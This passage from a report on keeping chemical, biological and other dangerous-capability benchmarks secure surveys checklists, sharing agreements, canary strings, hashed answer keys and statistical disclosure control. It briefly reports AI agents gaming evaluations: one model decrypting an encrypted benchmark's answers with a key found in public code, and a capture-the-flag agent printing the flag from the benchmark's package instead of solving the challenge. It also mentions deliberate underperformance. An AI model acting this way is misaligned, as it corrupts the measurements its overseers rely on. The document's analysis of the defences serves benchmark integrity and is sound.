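STREAM, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), covers many of the same points from the reader's perspective. Its 28 criteria cover what threat a chemical or biological test relates to, how the authors built and scored it, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's capabilities, how the model and human experts performed, and what would change the conclusion. To meet one criterion, a report must include an example item with an answer. A developer that withholds a detail for security reasons can still meet a criterion if a third party vouches for the detail.

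*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to three spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports predate STREAM, and McCaslin is an author of both papers, so the results are better read as a list of gaps than as a grade. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 11 of 20 for o3.

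No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what evidence would overturn its conclusion. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which puts example questions in its public tier.

Missing details can change what a score means. The o3 report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio, which owns the test, later had both models identify every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but described them so briefly that readers could not tell whether they called for facts or plans, which an example question would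 have shown.

### Sharing the whole set under an agreement

Developers need the questions to run a private test themselves. SecureBio has shared versions of the Virology Capabilities Test with developers for this purpose, and all three of the 2025 reports include one. The full set has 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses and leaves out overtly hazardous material. SecureBio has separate tests for general molecular biology and for work with pathogens of special concern.

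SecureBio also runs the test itself. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, with the service's biological content filter switched off. The newer version scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test.

Restricted sharing makes it hard for outsiders to know which test a developer ran, because they can't compare the files as they could with a public benchmark. The results in the o3 and Gemini reports come from an early variant with a slightly different set of questions, and the Beam model's report describes a test of 279 questions, while SecureBio counts 322.

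**Rules against training.** An owner that shares its questions usually asks the recipient not to train on them. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for benchmarks, recommends that every owner put such rules in writing, though it acknowledges that some owners can't enforce them. Even then, honest developers know from the written rules what is expected, and the owner has grounds for complaint if a developer breaks them.

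The example in *BetterBench* comes from MLCommons. Under the rules that Vidgen and colleagues published in 2024, a company submitting a model promises not to train "directly on or against" the prompts, and to retract its results if it later finds the prompts in its training data. It may not use the list of hazards to teach the model to refuse those topics wholesale. If it changes the model's instructions or safety features, it must present the changed system as untested. MLCommons can withdraw the right to use its trademark, publicly correct the record or permanently ban the system from the benchmark, even for an accidental breach.

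The ban is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to the system under test. Developers replace their models every few months, and its wording does not exclude a banned model's successor.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) keeps the penalties and the ban on raising scores without raising safety, but its list of main policies no longer includes the explicit rule against training on the prompts. MLCommons now offers the practice test for "iterative in-house alignment", or repeatedly adjusting a model against the public prompts. The hidden half then shows whether the improvement carries over to prompts the developer has not seen.

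Releasing 12,000 practice questions and restricting the rest is sensible for a test of whether a chatbot declines harmful requests, because a developer that practises on them may end up with a safer model. It would be a poor choice for a dangerous-capability benchmark, because the released questions would serve as training material for the dangerous skill.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also forbid anyone to publish unofficial results, including scores on the practice test. This stops developers from advertising scores they gave themselves, but it also discourages critics from reporting that a model does badly on the public prompts.

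An agreement is harder to trust when the developer also pays for the test. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled in 2024. On 20 December that year, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. At the same time, Epoch AI revised its paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the work.

In January 2025 it became widely known that some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not been told who was funding them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged the mistake and said that the contract had prevented an earlier announcement. OpenAI had access to much of the collection, including solutions, and had promised verbally not to train on it. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of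 them as a held-out set.

No evidence emerged in the dispute that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But Epoch AI could not observe the training, so it could not confirm that OpenAI had kept its promise not to. Even a company that kept such a promise could have used the score to choose between versions of a model, or hired mathematicians to write similar problems, which would be much easier with access to the originals.

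The 50 withheld solutions are a better safeguard because they depend less on OpenAI's good faith. At a score of 25%, 50 problems give a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so they could expose a score that came mostly from memorised answers but not one that was slightly inflated. A determined company could also pay experts to solve the 50 problems.

Repeating the test did not settle the matter either. When Epoch AI ran the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The released model differed from the announced one, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. Any of these differences could explain the lower score without cheating.

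Developers also often help to build dangerous-capability tests. The 2025 reports list biology tests that OpenAI produced with Gryphon Scientific and others that Anthropic produced with Faculty, a British AI company. A developer that helps to build a test has usually seen the items, whatever an agreement says about training. When a score is first published, readers need to know who paid for the test and who had the answers. Epoch AI's contributors needed the same information before they wrote the problems.

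### Markers that ask trainers to stay away

Some owners put a canary string in every file of a benchmark, which is a long random code, usually with a sentence asking people not to train on the file. A developer can search its training data for the code and drop every document that contains it. The code also works as a test, because a model that can complete it from the first few characters was almost certainly trained on it. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has about 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to guess.

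Evidence suggests that developers do not reliably respect these markers. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carries one, yet OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and left the benchmark out of its results. In 2024, users of the forum LessWrong reported that an early version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write out the BIG-bench marker. This shows that the developers had not filtered out every page with the marker, but not that the models had seen the test questions, because many web pages quote the marker without containing any test items.

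GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has more protection. Its files carry a canary string, and people who download them agree not to post examples online. Still, one of the base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* could write out about a third of the main set. Its developer may have ignored the canary string or collected copies that had lost it. The string is lost when somebody retypes a question, translates it or pastes it into a forum post.

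Adding canary strings takes almost no effort, so most owners may as well use them. Ghosh and colleagues' paper ends with a questionnaire about possible failures of AILuminate and the precautions against them, which appears to record canaries as a precaution that MLCommons had not adopted. Canaries have one small drawback for a dangerous-capability benchmark, which is that someone who wants hazardous training data can search for the string as easily as someone who wants to avoid it.

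### Transcripts that repeat the questions

A benchmark's owner can keep every item private and still expose them by publishing models' replies. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, encountered this problem while studying how small models answer the 198 questions in GPQA's hardest subset. The project stored each question only as a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can read the original, so the stored replies looked safe to release.

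Before publishing, Bahuguna searched the files for short runs of consecutive words from the restricted questions and found 5,669 matches across 198 files. The models had restated the questions while reasoning towards an answer, so the leak came from their replies, and no rule about storing prompts could have prevented it.

The number of matches doesn't measure how much of each question a reader could recover, because some matches may be common phrases and the check would miss a question that a model had paraphrased. But anyone who wanted the questions could combine many replies to the same item, and Bahuguna had collected at least 64 for each. The replies also contain proposed answers. Those from small models are mostly wrong, and even a majority vote over 64 replies from the better model was right only 37% of the time. A frontier model's transcripts would contain many more correct answers.

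Bahuguna split the release. Anyone can download the derived data, which reproduce every number in the paper but contain no question text, while the raw replies are available on request under the same terms as GPQA. Owners of dangerous-capability benchmarks could likewise publish whether each model got each item right but withhold its replies. That would meet part of the demand for item-level data, though outsiders could not check whether the grader had marked the replies correctly.

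### Retiring and replacing items

Even a careful owner has to replace benchmark items, because they leak or become too easy. MLCommons refreshes AILuminate periodically and requires anyone who reports a result from a retired version to label the result "obsolete". Vidgen and colleagues also considered publishing prompts after a delay, such as six months.

New items make scores hard to compare over time. Suppose the sourdough owner replaces 50 of the 200 items, and the new ones happen to be easier. A model that gets 60% of the old items right and 80% of the new ones will score

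(150 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.80) / 200 = 65%,

five points more than before, with no change in ability. The owner can correct for this by running older models on the new items too, provided that their developers still offer them.

Writing 50 simple replacement questions would cost only about $2,400 at WMDP's average of about $48 an item. Hard laboratory questions that need several specialists would cost far more.

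Most benchmark owners can publish retired items so that outsiders can see what the old scores meant. Owners of dangerous-capability benchmarks often can't, because a question that no longer distinguishes between models may still teach someone something dangerous. Moving retired items from the Forum's third tier to its second would be a reasonable compromise.

### Mistakes that outsiders cannot see

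Restricting access to questions also makes their flaws harder to find, because fewer people can check them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked a sample from a widely used public knowledge test and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Checks of public questions also revealed the clues in WMDP's answer options.

Errors in the answer key are a particular problem for dangerous-capability benchmarks because they tend to make a strong model look safer. If 20 of a benchmark's 200 listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. It would then fall below a developer's threshold for concern of 95%. Developers with access to the questions might notice the errors, but a company hoping for a low score has little reason to report them.

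One remedy is to let someone other than the owner see the items. Under STREAM, a third party can vouch for details that a developer can't publish, and the Forum suggests that evaluators sometimes share private datasets with one another through trusted networks. Owners can also be more open about how they made the test. For example, MLCommons' questionnaire records that contracts stop suppliers from selling the same prompts to other customers, and that nobody searched the web to check whether the prompts were already online.

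An audit of a random sample can give the public evidence about the quality of the withheld items without revealing any of them. Suppose independent auditors inspect 60 of 200 withheld items and find no mistakes. If nine or more of the 200 were faulty, the chance of missing all of them would be less than 4%, so the benchmark's owner can say with some confidence that at most eight are. However, the auditors must be able to recognise a wrong answer, and in a narrow field the few people who can may be the ones who wrote the test.

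## Publishing questions with hashed answers

Agreements, canary strings and access rules all depend on people keeping their promises. To let anyone run a test without signing anything, its owner can publish the questions in full and replace each answer with a hash, a string computed from the answer that nobody can turn back into it by calculation. A tester hashes the model's reply and checks whether the two hashes match. Websites store passwords in a similar way, and hashed benchmarks share the weaknesses of hashed passwords.

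### How websites store passwords

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives a completely different output, and there is no practical way to run the function backwards. When somebody signs up for a website, the site stores a hash of the password instead of the password itself. At the next login, it hashes what the visitor types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the password file therefore gets only hashes.

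Encryption, unlike hashing, is reversible by anyone with the key. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found an encrypted benchmark's password in public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

If there are few enough possible answers, someone can still recover a hashed answer by hashing them all and looking for a match. In 2012 Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, pointed out that a laptop could hash all billion possible Social Security numbers during a coffee break. By 2024 FTC staff said it would take seconds. A post on an LSE blog describes the same weakness in New York taxi records that replaced licence and medallion numbers with hashes. There were only about 22 million possible numbers, and hashing them all took less than two minutes.

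Websites protect hashed passwords in two main ways. They add salt, a different piece of text for each password, before hashing it. This stops an attacker from hashing a billion common passwords once and looking up every stolen hash in the resulting list. The attacker has to hash the guesses again for each user, even if the salt is public. Websites also use a hash function that is deliberately slow and needs a lot of memory. Somebody logging in barely notices the delay, but it slows down every one of an attacker's billion guesses.

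NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require salt, a slow hash function and a limit on failed login attempts. They also recommend mixing in a secret key that the site stores separately, which makes guessing impractical as long as the key stays secret. A published answer key can use salt and a slow hash function, but not a secret key or a limit on attempts, because testers need to check answers on their own machines.

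NIST forbids websites from storing password hints that strangers can see, or asking users security questions such as the name of their first pet. A benchmark that publishes each question beside its hashed answer gives attackers a similar hint, because the question narrows the range of answers they need to try.

### The hashmark protocol

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed using hashed answers to test models on subjects such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. The protocol needs several experts and an auditor, who assembles the benchmark without receiving a readable answer.

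1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes every answer with a slow function, using the question itself as salt, and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank, and hash and return their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, then any question on which the hashes disagree.
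4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, each with its hashed answer.

Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches, without an internet connection or anybody's permission.

The blind second round is the best part of the design because it lets the auditor check that experts agree without learning their answers. No office has to hold a complete, readable file of dangerous answers that somebody could steal. However, experts who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistake, and nobody can find it by reading the hashed key.

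The auditor also can't distinguish a scientific disagreement from a difference in wording. Suppose a sourdough question asks which bacterium is named after San Francisco's bread. One baker writes "Lactobacillus sanfranciscensis" and another writes "Fructilactobacillus sanfranciscensis", the name taxonomists adopted in 2020. They mean the same organism, but their hashes don't match, so the auditor throws the question out.

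### Which questions are suitable

Bricman concludes that each answer should be hard to guess and have a single exact written form. The paper's examples are the standard name of a chemical and its SMILES string, a line of text that describes a molecule's structure. But one molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, so the experts and the testers would all have to run the same program to put them into a standard form before hashing.

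Numerical answers can also cause problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) describes a mathematics problem with a listed answer of 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. The paper's starting model answered "12.7" or "12.70" in 57.8% of 128 attempts and "12.8" in 6.3%. A hashed key would have marked the more accurate answer wrong, and a tester could not have seen why from the hash.

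Most dangerous-capability tests don't meet both requirements. Multiple-choice questions have exact answers, but an attacker can try every option. Free-text answers are harder to guess, but two correct replies will almost never use identical words, and different wording produces a different hash.

Some scientific questions also have many right answers. For *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) assembled 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions. About two thirds belong to tasks that can accept more than one answer, such as proposing any plausible molecule with a given formula. A program can check whether a proposed molecule has the right properties, whereas a single hash can only confirm a match with one specific answer.

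Agent tasks usually have no answer to hash, since the tester judges what the model did. Capture-the-flag exercises are an exception because the flag is an exact and arbitrary piece of text. *CTFusion* (2026) documents an agent that skipped a hacking challenge by installing the benchmark's public software package and printing the flag from it. Storing the flag in the package only as a hash would have blocked that shortcut. But the practice system still has to contain a readable flag for the model to find, so anyone who downloads the whole exercise may be able to extract it.

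A matching flag also gives little evidence of how the model obtained it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. Only 62–87% of the recovered flags, depending on the case, had records confirming that the model had exploited a flaw. The other flags could have come from a published solution, a guess or a file left in the open.

### What guessing costs

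Bricman suggests settings for argon2id, a widely recommended slow hash function, at which one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. The table gives the cost of trying every candidate answer to a single question at that rate, assuming that a core costs 4 cents an hour to rent. An attacker would on average find the right answer after spending about half that.

| Possible answers | Number | One core | 1,000 cores | Rental cost |
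|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute | Under 1 cent |
| A model's 100 best guesses | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 minute | 7 cents |
| Ten statements, each true or false | 1,024 | 17 hours | 2 minutes | 68 cents |
| A list of a million chemical names | 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 17 hours | $670 |
| Any 12 lower-case letters | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 180 billion years | 180 million years | $64 trillion |

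These figures are probably generous to the benchmark's owner, because an attacker with well-optimised software may be able to compute hashes several times faster.

One core could recover the answers to the 200-item yes/no benchmark in three hours and 20 minutes, because each question needs only one hash. If the hash of "yes" doesn't match, the answer is no. WMDP's 4,157 four-option questions would need at most 16,628 hashes, or about 17 minutes on 1,000 cores. The Virology Capabilities Test has up to ten statements per question, so it would take the same cores a few hours.

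The owner could choose an even slower function, but it would slow honest testers by the same factor. To recover the answer key, an attacker needs roughly as much computation as an honest tester, multiplied by the number of guesses per question. If each hash took 100 minutes, a tester with one core would need two weeks to score a model on 200 questions, and an attacker with 100 guesses per question could still recover the answers for about $1,300.

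The protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper. NIST advises websites to make their hashes slower to compute over time. A site can do this when a user next logs in, but a benchmark's owner can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

The 100-guess row matters most because a language model can produce the list of guesses. A model that rarely gives the right answer first may still include it among 100 attempts, and comparing hashes then reveals which attempt was right. Bricman calls this "likelihood prioritization" and acknowledges that slow hashing and salt are the protocol's only defences against it.

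Bricman replies that a hashed benchmark only has to make the answers more expensive to obtain than they would be elsewhere. That may work for a list of a million chemicals, but a cost of 7 cents will not deter anybody. Bricman also argues that a model able to produce the answer within 100 attempts already had some of the knowledge, so the hash reveals less than it seems to.

This second reply is partly right, but it leaves out how hard it is to check an answer by other means. A baker with 100 suggestions for reviving a starter might need months to try them all. Someone with 100 suggestions for a laboratory procedure would also need equipment, materials and skill. With the hash, either of them could check the suggestions without trying them. For a novice, that may be more useful than the suggestions themselves, which any chatbot could have supplied.

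### Hashed answers as a training reward

Bricman also considers whether somebody could use the hashes to train a model to reach such answers by itself, which could be worse than the answers leaking. Bricman argues that the protocol prevents this because an answer is either completely right or completely wrong. A model gets no credit for coming closer, so the trainer can't guide it step by step, and the slow hash makes every check take a lot of computation.

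The argument is less plausible now than it was in December 2023, because developers now commonly train models with right-or-wrong rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the reward for tasks such as mathematics and coding is often just 0 or 1, depending on whether an automatic checker accepts the answer.

A popular training method, group relative policy optimisation, shows why partial credit is unnecessary. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each reward with the average for the group:

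advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model tries a question 64 times and four replies match the hash. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so each match has an advantage of about +3.9 and each miss about −0.26. Training then makes the reasoning behind the four matches more likely. If eight of the next 64 replies match, the trainer can see that the model has improved, even though no reply earned partial credit.

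Wang and colleagues used this method with right-or-wrong rewards on 1,209 mathematics problems. A small model's score on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and it rose just as far when they trained on only one well-chosen problem. Narayanan and colleagues applied the method to chemistry, with answers in the SMILES format that Bricman recommends. Nearly all of their rewards were also right-or-wrong, and the resulting model beat leading general-purpose models and human experts on molecular design tasks. A hash match would provide the same kind of reward wherever a question has one exact answer, though neither team used hashed answers.

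The cost of hashing would not stop a developer either. If a model tries 1,000 questions 64 times each, checking the replies takes at most 64,000 hashes. At Bricman's rate, that is about an hour on 1,000 cores, or $43 at the rental price above. Wang and colleagues scored 1,024 replies at each training step, so 1,000 steps with their settings would need at most 1.02 million hashes, or about 17 hours on the same cores. These are simple calculations, and no experiment has measured the actual cost. A real run should need fewer hashes, because the developer can save earlier results and, once one reply to a question has matched, check later replies by comparing the text.

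This kind of training does require the model to succeed sometimes. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) points out that if every attempt at a question fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Narayanan and colleagues found that up to 90% of the groups in a training batch could be useless because every attempt in the group had earned the same reward. They dealt with this by first training the model to imitate worked examples and by returning to questions on which it had recently had mixed results.

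It is also unclear how much a model would learn beyond the benchmark's own answers. The single mathematics problem that worked so well was one the model could already nearly solve. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from their full set of problems to the model learning to format its answers properly. Encouraging the model to vary its output, with no reward for correct answers, raised its MATH500 score by about 27 points. So part of the improvement came from drawing out ability the model already had.

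A model trained on a few hundred obscure facts would probably memorise them rather than learn a general skill. Bricman's preference for obscure answers therefore protects against training better than all-or-nothing scoring does. The protection is weakest for questions that require reasoning, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, and a high score on those is usually more worrying than a high score on recalling names.

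### Feedback, repeated attempts and false reports

With a hashed key, a tester can see exactly which answers are right. Bricman considers revealing only the number of correct answers, perhaps with a cryptographic accumulator, which represents a set of items by a single value. But an accumulator still lets people check whether a particular answer belongs to the set. Even if only the total were revealed, a tester could work out which answers are right by changing one at a time and seeing whether the total changes.

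An owner could make the feedback coarser by hashing several answers together. If three questions each have 100 plausible answers, an attacker can crack each one separately with 300 hashes in total, for about 20 cents. A joint hash of all three has a million combinations and would cost up to $670 to crack. A model trained against the joint hash would also be rewarded much less often. But the tester would learn only whether all three answers are right. A model that gets 80% of individual questions right would match only about half of the joint hashes, and one faulty answer in the key would spoil three questions.

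Testing happens offline, so the owner can't tell how many versions of a model a developer tried before reporting a score. An evaluation server could at least count the attempts. The developer can also invent a score. Bricman accepts that hashmarks help only people who sincerely want to know what their own models can do, and hopes that cryptographic proofs will eventually let a developer show that a reported score is true. Hashing also doesn't help if the model deliberately underperforms.

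Two later proposals also publish the questions and protect the answers. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) asks developers to submit a cryptographic proof that an answer is correct, which anyone can verify without seeing the answer. The paper tests this on logic puzzles and a number-theory problem, where a calculation can show whether an answer is right. Few questions about laboratory work can be checked this way, because most require comparison with an expert's answer or an experiment.

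*CapBencher* is designed to expose overfitting. The owner writes questions that have several equally correct answers and randomly picks only one to put in the key. For example, a question might ask how many feedings a starter needs and tell the model to give either that number or the number plus one. Even a perfect model would then match the key only about half the time. On 200 such questions the standard error is 3.5 points, so a score of 70% would be overwhelming evidence that the model had learned the key.

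The two ideas would work well together. If the owner hashed the randomly chosen answers, a developer that trained against the hashes would push its score above the limit and reveal what it had done, provided it reported the score honestly.

### When the questions are hazardous

Hashing the answers leaves the questions readable. In an online discussion of Bricman's proposal, someone who was writing sensitive evaluations called this its biggest problem, because the questions contain too much dangerous information even without the answers. Owners could mix in less relevant questions, but this would work only if readers could not tell which ones mattered. The commenter thought some questions would be unsafe to publish among any plausible number of distractors, and preferred to have a trusted third party run the test in private.

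The objection is serious, and the need for exact answers strengthens it. A vague question such as "How would you revive a neglected starter?" reveals little, but it has no single answer to hash. To get one, the owner has to specify the flour, the temperature and the number of weeks without feeding, and the reader learns something from each detail about what matters.

Bricman recognises that questions can draw attention to dangerous subjects, and cites evidence that al-Qaeda took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly expressed concern that they were easy to make. Conspicuously hiding the answers may make people more eager to find them. Some might mean no harm and just enjoy cracking a difficult code, but any answers they posted would be just as dangerous.

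Bricman suggests adding decoys, so that most of the published questions are unimportant. If only 10% of them concern serious hazards, someone looking for a weapon would waste time on the rest. The idea comes from leaks of hashed passwords, which often contain millions of entries, few of which belong to anyone important, so attackers have to spread their effort.

Decoys give little protection against an automated attack. If 200 of 2,000 questions are real, trying 100 guesses on every question would still cost only about $130. Writing the 1,800 decoys would cost about $86,000 at WMDP's average price per item, and an expert might be able to tell them from the real questions anyway.

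Decoys also make the score harder to interpret. Bricman notes that if 90% of the questions are decoys, a model could score 90% while missing every hazardous question, or 10% by answering only those correctly. Both cases are very unlikely, but smaller distortions are plausible. If a model improved by 30 points on the real questions and stayed the same on the decoys, its total would rise by only three points.

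As a partial remedy, the owner could keep a private list of the real questions, ask developers which items their models answered correctly, and score the real ones separately. The owner would have to be careful about publishing those scores, because anyone who also had the item-by-item results of enough models could work out which questions were real.

Bricman also suggests releasing the questions in stages, with the more sensitive ones encrypted using the answers to the earlier ones as the key. A tester would have to solve one first-stage question, or perhaps all of them, to see the second stage. Novices would then see only the less sensitive questions.

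Requiring every answer would shut out many honest testers as well. A model that gets 90% of questions right has only a 12% chance of answering 20 in a row correctly, assuming its errors are independent. Publishing a separate hash for each first-stage answer would make attacks easier, because attackers could crack the answers one by one. Anyone who unlocked the second stage could also post it for everyone else. Another drawback, raised by Bricman, is that staging concentrates attention on the first-stage questions, while decoys are supposed to spread it out.

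### Use in practice

No developer or government institute appears to have used a hashed benchmark to test a model on a hazardous subject. Bricman's paper describes a protocol but does not include a finished benchmark. Trial versions were supposed to follow within weeks, but there is no sign that anyone else adopted them.

The format of existing tests probably explains part of this. WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test have answers that anyone could guess from a short list, and graders mark many of the more realistic tests against a rubric. An owner would have to write new questions whose answers suit hashing, and most of these questions would test recall of names and structures instead of the practical troubleshooting that worries biosecurity experts.

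Hashing still keeps developers from accidentally training on the answers, even if they filter their data carelessly, because a web crawler that collects a hashed answer key gets no readable answers. An owner loses little by hashing the answers if they are long and exact and the questions are safe to publish.

Hashing is more secure when an owner uses it to identify a whole private test, such as one of the several versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio could publish one hash for each version, computed from the complete file and a long, secret random code. An auditor who later received the file and the code could confirm which version a developer had used. Anyone else trying to guess the file's contents from the hash would also have to guess the code, which would be infeasible.

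## What statistical agencies learned about publishing from secret records

A hash can show which version of a secret test a developer used, but not how well the model did. Showing that requires publishing a score, which is calculated from the hidden answers. Statistical agencies have had the same problem for much longer. They promise to keep the records of people and businesses confidential, then publish figures calculated from those records, sometimes billions of them. Their methods for avoiding exposing anyone are called statistical disclosure control, and several turned out to be weaker than the agencies believed.

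### The classic tools

The most obvious step is to remove names and addresses. An agency can also coarsen the data, for example by giving ages in five-year bands or naming a county instead of a street. It can leave a table cell blank if the figure describes only a few people.

Suppressing one cell of a table, by leaving it blank, may not hide its value. Suppose a table shows 60 bakers in a county, with 40 in one town, 17 in another and a blank for the third. Anyone can subtract to find that the third town has three. To protect those three, the agency has to blank a second cell, such as the 17, even though the bakers in that town needed no protection.

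Swapping exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households in other neighbourhoods before the agency counts anything, so a reader who finds the only 80-year-old on a block can't be sure the entry is real. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024) points out that swapping 1% of records leaves the other 99% unchanged, while swapping a large share can destroy the relationships between variables that researchers want to study.

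The statistician Stanley Warner suggested in *Randomized Response* (1965) that people could add the uncertainty themselves as they answer. Suppose an interviewer wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Each respondent secretly spins a pointer, which lands on "I have cheated" three times in four and on "I have never cheated" otherwise, and then says only whether the statement is true. A "yes" doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But if a fraction π of the respondents have cheated, the expected fraction of yeses is

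λ = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π), so π = (λ − 0.25) / 0.5.

If 40% say yes, an estimated 30% have cheated. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of that estimate is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everybody had answered directly and honestly. An advantage of Warner's method is that anyone can calculate both the protection and the loss of accuracy. Differential privacy develops the same idea by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probability of any published result.

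With the older tools, agencies usually judged each publication separately. The National Academies' report warns that this underestimates the risk, because each new statistic leaks a little about the confidential records and the leaks add up.

### Attacks on records without names

In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers hospital records on about 135,000 people. It had removed the names but left in each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and looked for the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had his birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his hospital record.

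Sweeney later estimated, in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), that birth date, sex and ZIP code were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got lower figures: 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 census.

The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones re-examined the Weld case in 2012. The voter list had about 54,000 names in a city of nearly 100,000 people, so another man with Weld's birth date could have lived in the same ZIP code without being on the list. Weld had also collapsed at a public event, and newspapers had reported his hospital stay. Sweeney could not have been nearly so sure of a match for an ordinary patient. Barth-Jones is right that the voter list alone could not make the match certain, but an attacker may be content with a probable match.

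In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, showed that an attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates could find that person's record for 99% of subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. With dates accurate to three days, two ratings were enough for 68%. Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the data with public reviews by about 50 users of the film site IMDb and found two very likely matches. Netflix cancelled a second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and questions from the FTC.

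Coarsening birth dates would have protected Weld, but coarsening a few columns would not have protected the people in the Netflix data, because almost any handful of ratings could identify somebody.

Averages can also reveal whose data went into them. Geneticists used to publish how common a variant was among a study's patients at each of many thousands of places in the genome. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed how to test whether a particular person was among those patients. Suppose 40% of gene copies in the general population have a certain variant, compared with 42% in the study. Somebody who carries the variant is slightly closer to the study's average than to the population's. One such comparison reveals almost nothing, but tens of thousands added together can show whether the person was in the study. The method could detect a person who had contributed less than 0.1% of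 the DNA in a mixture.

If everyone in the study has the same disease, knowing that a person took part reveals the diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health responded in 2008 by taking such averages off its public website and making researchers apply for them. It restored open access for most studies in 2018 because it judged the benefits worth the small risk.

*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) covers 14 attacks. On average, the attackers identified about 26% of the records, with a very wide margin of error. But the data's owner had followed an existing standard for removing identifying details in only two cases. In the one that involved health data, the attackers identified two patients out of 15,000.

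The famous attacks are therefore weak evidence about carefully prepared data, and Barth-Jones and El Emam make a good case that people exaggerate the usual risk. But the review can count only published attacks, and an agency can't infer from a low success rate in 2011 what somebody could do later with better outside data.

### Recovering a secret list from approximate totals

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003) that an attacker can uncover secret data without seeing individual records. In their model, a database holds one secret bit, a 0 or a 1, for each of *n* people. The attacker asks how many people in a chosen group have a 1, and the agency replies with a number that may be slightly wrong. After many such questions, the attacker looks for any list of *n* bits that fits all the replies.

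To see why this works, take 200 people and a candidate list that is wrong about 40 of them. The attacker picks a group by tossing a coin for each person. About 20 of the 40 errors fall in the group, and some of them raise the candidate's count while others lower it. The count will typically be wrong by about

√40 / 2 ≈ 3.

If the agency's replies are never off by more than one, each random question has at least a 43% chance of ruling out any given list with 40 or more errors. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible lists, but 300 questions would almost certainly eliminate all those with 40 or more errors. Any list that still fitted the replies would be right about at least 161 of the 200 people.

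Searching through so many lists one by one is impossible, so Dinur and Nissim also gave an efficient method based on linear programming, a standard technique for solving large systems of constraints. They showed generally that if the error in the replies is much smaller than √*n*, someone who asks enough questions can recover almost the whole list. This holds whether the error comes from random noise or from rounding, because the proof depends only on the size of the error.

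For a benchmark of 200 items, √200 is about 14 items, or 7 percentage points. The theorem leaves out constants, so this figure is a rough scale rather than a threshold, and an error of 10 items might defeat a particular attack while an error of 14 might not. But an error of one item is clearly too small if a developer can ask as many questions as it likes.

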